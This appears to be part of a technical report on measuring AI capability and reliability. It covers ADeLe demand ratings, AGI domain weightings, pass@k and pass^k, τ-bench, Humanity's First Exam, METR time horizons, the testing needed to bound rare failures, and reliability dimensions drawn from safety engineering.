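The tester should predict failure because the model is two levels short on the second ability, though it has more than enough of the other three. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25. Raising the third ability from 4 to 5 would make no difference, but raising the second from 2 to 4 would bring the chance of success to about 50%, the success rate defined for an ability of 4 at level 4.

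The same comparison explains the DeepSeek model's scattered results. Its abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical question from GSM8K, on which it scored 90.5%, has demands of 2, 1 and 0. Typical questions from OlymMATH Hard, on which it scored 13.3%, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier version of OlymMATH, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

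Across the 15 models in the study, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, though the earlier version of the paper warns that only around 300 questions tested this.

### What existing benchmarks test

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions cover a wide range of levels, defined as an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average for every unrelated demand is below 2.

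None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria, and only five were sensitive to even one of the abilities they were meant to measure. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning was sensitive only to knowledge of the applied and social sciences. MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations, was sensitive only to attention and scanning, so it mainly tests whether a model can find the right details in what it has read.

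These cut-offs are strict. A set of uniformly difficult logic puzzles would fail the sensitivity test because its levels hardly vary, yet it could still show whether a model can solve them. It is also hard to write an advanced question that demands little comprehension, whatever the subject. Even so, the results are a good reason not to measure breadth by counting benchmarks. For example, several benchmarks in the battery are meant to test reasoning about time, but three of them were sensitive only to everyday knowledge.

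### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 ratings and guessability score, without running the model. They compared this approach with two classifiers that used the question's text, one a fine-tuned Llama model and the other based on averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words).

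The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. More accurate models count for more in the averages.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

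On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, although the classifier took four seconds to train and the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings had a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than chance. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

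An AUROC of 0.75 still leaves many mistakes. The drop from familiar tasks to unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but that of OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The drop matters to buyers, who will often want to know how a strong model will do on something new.

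Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o. The matching figure in the paper is an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

The predictions support the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the classifiers didn't use the profiles. The predictions also don't show that there are 18 separate abilities. The earlier version of the paper reports that the six most useful scales predicted success about as well as all 18. Someone who only wants predictions could drop the other twelve, but would learn less about why a model fails.

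All 15 models are now old. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, a December 2024 version of o1, five Llama 3 models and four small DeepSeek models. According to Microsoft's summary, GPT-5 shows gains over standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want. In a newer application, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the 18 ADeLe ratings as the starting point for the classifiers in their propensity research. Testers would need harder questions to profile today's strongest models properly. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating everything at 5+ again with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+, which would leave the existing ratings unchanged.

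### GPT-4o as annotator and test subject

GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested, but it also rated the demands of every question, flagged questions with poor wording or doubtful answers, and graded the models' responses together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4o tends to rate a question as demanding when it can't answer it, its own failures would look more predictable than they are. It was in fact the most predictable of the 15 on familiar tasks, although Llama 3.1 405B was close behind at 0.87.

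To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, three people per question, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. The researchers measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would produce. On average, GPT-4o's agreement with the group's final ratings was 0.86, and the people's agreement with each other before the meeting was 0.83. But all five had co-written the paper, and people new to the rubrics might agree less.

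A second check, which used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o to rate the questions, is more convincing. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, and the predictions were about as good. The ratings therefore don't depend on GPT-4o's peculiarities, though the two models could still make some of the same mistakes.

The grading was correct in 98 of 100 sampled cases. The filter for doubtful answers is harder to assess. A human judge reviewed 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o considered wrong, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6%, and was unsure about the rest. The filter probably removed some sound but difficult questions, and the battery already has too few difficult ones.

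### Ten domains at 10% each

ADeLe covers only text and doesn't produce an overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also covers images and sound, and combines the results into an overall score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of studies showing which test scores rise and fall together.

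The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. Their results for two OpenAI models were:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
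| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domain scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than its predecessor's, but it gained no points for storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them later. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each ability directly because a system may otherwise hide a missing ability with a workaround, such as rereading a long transcript instead of remembering it.

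A score that weights domains equally still depends on how the domains are divided. In CHC theory, long-term storage and retrieval is one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which gives long-term memory 20 points. If they had kept it as one domain and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

The choice of which abilities to leave out matters even more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of 16 human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues removed six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but its generality score gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. A system that thought flawlessly but had no body would score 100% on the ten domains and 50% on the generality score.

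### Reynolds's alternative weights

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the ten-domain definition a "flat checklist". The total does work like a checklist, because points from any part can make up for points missing elsewhere. General knowledge, for instance, consists of five parts worth 2 points each. But the label is a little unfair to the definition as a whole, since ten graded scores are a capability profile. Equal weights also treat slowness and the inability to retain anything as equivalent failures. Reynolds objects that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that can't retain anything is missing something essential to general intelligence.

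He proposes to weight each domain by how central it is to intelligence:

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

The term g is the domain's share of the "g-loadings", which measure how strongly each ability correlates with general ability in people. The term s is the domain's share based on a judgement about which abilities depend on which. λ is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data always count for more. Evaluators would report the result next to the equal-weight total. Reynolds says that if the two differ by less than 5 points, equal weighting was essentially harmless.

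Reynolds offers an illustrative set of weights. Elsewhere in the paper he describes an imaginary system with a score from 0 to 100 in each domain, and the two can be put together:

| Domain | Score | Points with equal weights | Reynolds's weight | Points with his weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 8.0 | 13% | 10.4 |
| Reading and writing | 75 | 7.5 | 12% | 9.0 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 7.0 | 13% | 9.1 |
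| Reasoning | 85 | 8.5 | 14% | 11.9 |
| Working memory | 72 | 7.2 | 12% | 8.6 |
| Long-term storage | 45 | 4.5 | 7% | 3.2 |
| Long-term retrieval | 50 | 5.0 | 7% | 3.5 |
| Visual processing | 68 | 6.8 | 8% | 5.4 |
| Auditory processing | 60 | 6.0 | 8% | 4.8 |
| Speed | 90 | 9.0 | 6% | 5.4 |
| Total | | 69.5 | 100% | 71.3 |

The totals differ by only 1.8 points because the system gains about 11 points in the first five domains and loses about 9 in the others. By Reynolds's rule, the choice of weights is therefore harmless here. But a small gap doesn't show that a system's abilities are even, or that the weightings give each domain similar importance.

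Reynolds also gives storage a surprisingly low weight. His argument starts from the idea that storage is essential, yet he weights it at 7%, down from 10% and below auditory processing. If the imaginary system lost all its long-term storage, its score would fall by 4.5 points with equal weights but only 3.2 with his. His weights would also raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, although GPT-5 scored zero for storage.

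In Reynolds's defence, he calls the weights illustrative, and he gives storage and retrieval 14% together, the same as reasoning. If they counted as one domain out of nine, an equal share would be 11%, so he could say that he had raised the weight of long-term memory. But that argument depends on how the domains are divided.

The g-loadings are probably the main problem. They describe how abilities vary together among people, nearly all of whom can form long-term memories. An ability can have a modest loading and still be essential, just as differences in heart size might do little to predict who wins a race. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are only correlations. He would eventually like to weaken one ability at a time in AI systems and see what happens to the rest.

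Even with perfect weights, a weighted average can't make storage essential, because a high score in one domain can always make up for a low score in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalizes low scores more heavily. It gives the imaginary system 68.0. If the system's storage score fell from 45 to 5, the equal-weight average would drop by only 4 points, to 65.5, but the geometric mean would drop to about 55. If storage fell to zero, so would the geometric mean. An evaluator could also set a minimum score for each domain. Both methods treat every domain as essential unless the evaluator exempts some, and it is hard to see why a system should fail because it can't judge music.

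### Three measures of stability

Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once. A model that scores 70% on reasoning today might score 30% tomorrow in a new session. He proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1, but hasn't yet tried them on real systems.

The profile index measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. The tester repeats all ten domain tests after a delay, with some tools removed, or with reworded questions. The index is (1 + r)/2, where r is the average correlation between the original scores and the new ones. Reynolds suggests that 0.85 or more indicates a robust pattern. Because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, a system whose scores all fall by half still gets a 1. He therefore also reports the ratio of the new average to the old one, which would be 0.5 here.

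Both numbers can stay high despite a serious loss. Suppose the imaginary system's storage score falls from 45 to zero in a new session and nothing else changes. The correlation is still 0.89, so the profile index is 0.95, and the average is 94% of what it was. The system looks robust by these measures, even though it has lost an ability that Reynolds considers essential.

The durable learning index should show whether a system retains what it is taught. The tester teaches the system new facts and procedures, then tests it immediately and again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The index is the average share of the original score that remains. If a system scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, the shares are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the index is 0.5. However, the formula doesn't subtract what the system knew before the lesson. A system that could already answer 60%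 of the questions, reached 80% after the lesson and fell back to 60% in every later test would score 0.75 despite retaining nothing from the lesson. A tester could fix this by comparing only the gains over the pre-lesson score.

The last index measures whether a system corrects its mistakes over as many as five attempts with minimal feedback:

error-decay index = I × (1 − B)

I is the share of the original errors eliminated by the last attempt, and B is the share of the total movement in the error rate between attempts that was upward. If the error rate goes from 80% to 60%, then to 70%, 40% and 20%, I is 0.75. The error rate moves 80 percentage points in total, 10 of them upward, so B is 0.125 and the index is about 0.66.

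Reynolds combines the three indices with a geometric mean because he thinks strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.67. He doesn't apply the same reasoning to the ten domains, though it would have supported his point about storage much better than his weights do.

Reynolds also uses the indices to judge a system's tools. Suppose two systems both score 80% on retrieval. The first system's score falls to 45% when the tester limits the text it can reread, and to 20% when the tester removes that text. The second uses a database, and its score falls to 70% when the tester corrupts part of the database and to 65% when the tester switches it off. He would score systems with their tools weakened or removed, so that the first gets little credit for what it can only look up. That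 makes sense for a definition of general intelligence, but a company that will never switch off the database may reasonably prefer the score with the tools in place.

### Human categories and machine abilities

ADeLe and the ten-domain definition both use categories from human psychology, which may not suit machines. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying CHC theory to language models is a category error. The theory is based on how abilities vary together among people, and they might vary together differently among models.

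There is some evidence of a general factor in models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, but the researchers couldn't interpret the four narrower factors beneath the general one. The paper concludes that this result doesn't establish the CHC categories for AI. Evaluators may still use the categories to plan a battery that covers more than one familiar type of question.

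Psychologists drew up the CHC categories before anyone saw the results for AI. The advantage of a fixed plan like this, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, is that nobody can drop a domain in which a system does badly without announcing the change. The paper separates the origin of the theory from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests. A century of research on people can support the list of domains, but not the decision to give each one a weight of 10%.

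Zhou and colleagues rely less on human data than Hendrycks and colleagues do. They drew on research into animals and AI as well as people, and they don't assume that abilities cluster in machines as they do in humans. In the earlier version of their paper, they say that "working memory" and "processing speed" aren't very insightful for AI systems, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give those two domains a fifth of the total score.

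ADeLe's levels still depend on how many people could answer a question. A model may correctly answer a question that almost nobody can, or fail one that almost everybody can. Such mismatches were not the norm, since success rates fell as the levels rose, and this made the ratings useful for prediction. The fall was steep for attention and gentler for knowledge of the social sciences, where a question's level predicts least well whether a model will get it right. The human scales seem to work well enough for the models in the study, but testers will have to check this again for new kinds of system.

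### Single-number indices

Some organisations, such as the research group Epoch AI, combine many benchmarks into one number to follow progress over time. Since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The downloadable models were about four months behind.

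An overall index is useful for seeing how quickly one group of models is catching up with another, which would be tedious to work out from 18 separate scores. But an 8-point gap on the index doesn't show which tasks the weaker models fail. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggled. A company that needs a system to improve on the job would have to look at a test of that ability, whatever the system's overall score.

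## Reliability across repeated attempts

Tern reviewed 80% of the contracts correctly on an average attempt, but it got only 45% of them right on all five attempts. Both figures come from the same runs. Evaluators have three standard measures for describing results like these:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
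- pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If a system has probability p of solving a task, and each attempt is independent of the others, then:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester works these out for each task and averages them over all tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Tern's 45% is its pass^5.

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can have a model write several versions of a program and run tests to find one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where each customer has only one conversation and the company needs every conversation to go well.

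A tester never knows p, only that c out of n attempts succeeded. Raising c/n to the power k seems the obvious estimate of pass^k, but on average it is too high. A fair coin, for example, has a 25% chance of landing heads twice in a row. If a tester tosses it twice and squares the share of heads, the average result is 37.5%. Yao and colleagues give formulas without this bias:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

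pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the formula for pass^k gives the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose a system solves a task on six of eight attempts. Of the 70 possible groups of four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. Every group of four contains at least one success, because there were only two failures, so pass@4 is 100%.

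### Two systems that both score 80%

Suppose System A always solves 80 of a tester's 100 tasks and never solves the other 20. System B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |

A programmer with good automatic tests should prefer System B. Four attempts will almost always produce at least one program that passes, whereas System A will never solve its 20 bad tasks, however often the programmer retries. (An attacker who can retry until something works would make the same choice.)

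A company that produces the same hundred reports every month, with nobody checking them, should prefer System A. After a trial period, the company can give System A the 80 reports it always gets right and leave the other 20 to staff. System B would get about 20 reports wrong each month, and different ones each time.

This advantage depends on tasks recurring. If every task is new and nobody can predict which ones System A will fail, the two systems are about equally useful, because each fails one task in five.

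The company can also make System B more reliable by spending more on it. If each task has a single correct answer, the company can run System B five times and take the answer that most of the runs give. At least three of the five runs will be correct 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help System A, because all of its runs on a task give the same answer.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Tern would have got 33% of the contracts right on all five attempts if it were like System B, and 80% if it were like System A. It got 45%, which suggests that it handles some contracts reliably and is erratic on many others.

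### Customer service over eight attempts

τ-bench tests customer-service agents at an imaginary online shop (115 tasks) and an imaginary airline (50 tasks). A GPT-4 model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent looks up and changes records with software tools, and it has to follow the company's written rules. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer any figures they needed.

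Vague instructions would make a reliable agent look unreliable, because the customer might ask for different things on different runs. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that allow only one correct outcome. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the ones it rarely or never solved. The scoring can still be too generous, because an agent may end up with the correct database even if it processes a return without waiting for the customer to confirm.

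GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on an average attempt. Its pass^8 in the shop was about 25%. A system like System A would have stayed at 61%, and a system with a 61% chance on every task would have dropped to 2%. GPT-4o could therefore do some tasks reliably but succeeded at many others only some of the time.

GPT-4o is now outdated, but researchers still use the metric. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to show how much of a system's single-attempt success rate remains when all three attempts at a task must succeed. System A would get a ratio of 1 and System B 0.64. A system that always solves the same 5% of tasks would also get 1, so the ratio is only useful alongside pass@1, which *SEATauBench* also reports.

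The simulated customer in τ-bench words its requests differently from run to run. An agent may fail on a later attempt because of its own randomness or because the customer phrased a request confusingly. On τ-bench, pass^k therefore mixes reliability with robustness. Rabanser and colleagues also use τ-bench but measure the two separately.

### Humanity's First Exam

Customer service is difficult enough that some failures are unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google released in November 2026, measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

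The researchers began by collecting popular social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded this collection into 500 trial questions, which they used to identify 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new "seed" questions for each skill and kept a seed only if it met three requirements:

- It tested a single skill.
- At least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
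- Reviewers agreed that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

In all, 321 seeds met these requirements. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts covering 20 of the skills, in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of a seed and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout. Models answer in a single turn, so that the results don't depend on a scaffold.

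Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" for consistency across these variations as well as across repeated runs. Their strict measure, family pass^4, applies pass^k to a whole family and requires four successes within it, while the lenient version, family pass@4, requires only one. They call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. Family pass^4 seems to be an average of each family's estimated chance of success rather than a count of perfect families, because the best score, 92.4%, doesn't match a whole number of the 136 families (125 would be 91.9% and 126 would be 92.6%).

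The researchers tested 18 models from several companies. The five best had these results:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best strict score. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The paper charts twelve of the models. All twelve scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, but the lowest strict score among them was 18.6%.

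Much of the drop for the best models follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, independently of the others, will get four in a row right 89% of the time, which is close to the average of 85.8%. The best models' errors therefore seem to be scattered over many families instead of concentrated in a few that they can't solve. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, because there is no short list of families to avoid.

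However, the gap doesn't show whether a model is inconsistent on the same prompt. Suppose a model reads three neon signs correctly every time and misreads the fourth every time. It would get full marks for that family on the lenient measure and lose marks on the strict one, even though repeating any single prompt gives the same result. Pass^k for individual prompts measures reliability in this narrower sense.

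The researchers discarded every seed that all five models had answered correctly on all four attempts, so the benchmark contains only families of questions on which at least one model had already made a mistake. The 85.8% figure therefore also doesn't mean that leading models get one easy question in seven wrong. Their failure rate on easy questions in general would include the discarded ones and would surely be lower.

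The filter didn't select only difficult questions, though. Five models each attempted every seed four times, for 20 attempts per seed. If every model had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, there was still an 18% chance that at least one attempt would fail and make the question eligible.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, though that share partly depends on how many prompts include pictures. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because more careful reasoning would still start from the wrong facts. A company that uses a model only for text may see fewer failures than the overall score suggests, and one that uses it to read photographs of damaged cars may see more.

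Google keeps about 80% of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It also launched a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### How long a task can be at a given success rate

These measures all give a system's success rate on a fixed set of tasks. METR, a research non-profit, instead fixes the success rate and measures how long tasks can get before a system falls below it. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a system's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can manage at the chosen rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

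METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

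Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The parameter α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For OpenAI's earlier o3 model, the two horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of about five for both models.

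In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of METR's tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The two figures for GPT-5 determine its curve, with β at about 0.56, and the formula then gives its horizon at any other success rate. The last column shows the results for a model with a 27-hour horizon, assuming its curve is equally steep.

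| Required success rate | GPT-5 (2025) | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

Only GPT-5's first two figures and the 27 hours come from METR. The others are extrapolations, and the curve may well be steeper or shallower for the new tasks. Even so, the same model could be described as able to do more than three days' work or a few minutes' work, depending on how often it has to succeed.

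The choice of success rate matters less for the speed of progress. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If both double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does, a shorter delay than the table might suggest.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be so short that designing them and timing people on them would be hard. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because a system can't succeed 99% of the time if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

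The bottom rows of the table are also hard to trust because METR's formula makes less accurate predictions for short tasks. It assumes that every doubling in a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside this range. GPT-5's horizons at 80%, 90% and 95% all fall within it.

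Estimates for the longest tasks are imprecise for a different reason. There are few such tasks, and METR often has to estimate how long a person would take. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's previous set of tasks, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a large change, but it is smaller than the difference between a 50% and an 80% horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

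A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether a system is more like System A or System B. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who regularly needs one of the tasks GPT-5 always completed can rely on it for that task, even though the task is several times longer than GPT-5's 80% horizon.

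### How much reliability a job needs

A success rate of 50% can be enough to save time if somebody can check the result quickly. Suppose a task takes a programmer two hours by hand, and checking the AI's attempt takes ten minutes. If the programmer lets the AI try first and redoes the failures, the average time per task is 10 minutes plus half of 120 minutes, or 70 minutes. In general, letting the AI try first saves time whenever its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time by hand, which is about 8% in this example.

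The required success rate rises quickly when checking is slow. If the programmer needs 90 minutes to check a two-hour task, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to be worth using.

If nobody checks an AI's work, how reliable it needs to be depends mostly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an AI saves a shop $20 each time it handles a refund, and a serious mistake costs the shop $2,000. The shop breaks even at one mistake in every hundred refunds, so it needs a success rate above 99%. If a mistake costs $20,000, it needs a rate above 99.9%.

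Jobs with many steps are hard to complete for the same reason that pass^k falls as k grows. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Unless it can notice and fix its mistakes, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step to finish the job 90% of the time.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

Confirming that a system succeeds 99.9% of the time takes far more testing than most benchmarks involve. If a system fails with probability f, the chance that a tester sees no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. The tester can be 95% confident that f is no higher than the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

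f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Tern might therefore review a contract correctly five times in a row and still get it wrong almost half the time. The shop with the $20,000 mistakes would need about 3,000 refunds without a serious error before it could let the AI work unsupervised. With one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the shop would need roughly 4,700 refunds.

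Benchmarks are usually much too small to confirm that a model's failure rate is very low. Even if a model never made a mistake on the 136 families of Humanity's First Exam, its failure rate on similar families could be as high as 2%.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the runs are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, METR's formula would predict about 60%. Once a tester has seen a system succeed at a task twice, a third run usually adds little information.

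Statisticians allow for this by working out an effective number of runs:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. METR's evaluations have six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in total. If r were 0.5, those runs would give only as much information as about 286 independent runs.

The best way to divide up test runs depends on the job. A company that will use a system for one task every day should run that task thousands of times, while a company whose customers make many kinds of requests learns more from running thousands of different tasks once each. In both cases the 3/n rule covers only conditions like those in the test. If the shop tested its refund system on typed requests, 3,000 successes put no upper bound on its failure rate once customers start sending photographs of their receipts.

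## Robustness and predictability of failure

Robustness is how well performance holds when wording, tools or surroundings change but the task stays the same. Photographed receipts, for example, would test the robustness of the shop's refund system. Predictability is how well a system's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.

If the shop's system always gives the same answer to the same message but misreads any message with a typing error, it is consistent but not robust. If it also reports 95% confidence after every refund, whether or not the refund was correct, staff can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check.

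The second tester measured Tern's robustness but never asked Tern how confident it was, so the results show nothing about its predictability.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns:

- consistency: US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time
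- robustness: manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration
- predictability: nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail
- safety: aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for all four together. In traditional engineering, the word means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They think this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will face.

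Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set a stricter standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. If the model, prompt or tools change, the evidence may no longer apply. By that standard, the scores from the Princeton study describe how agents behaved in two test settings but don't certify the agents for any job.

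The study has twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay stable |
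| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are in different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
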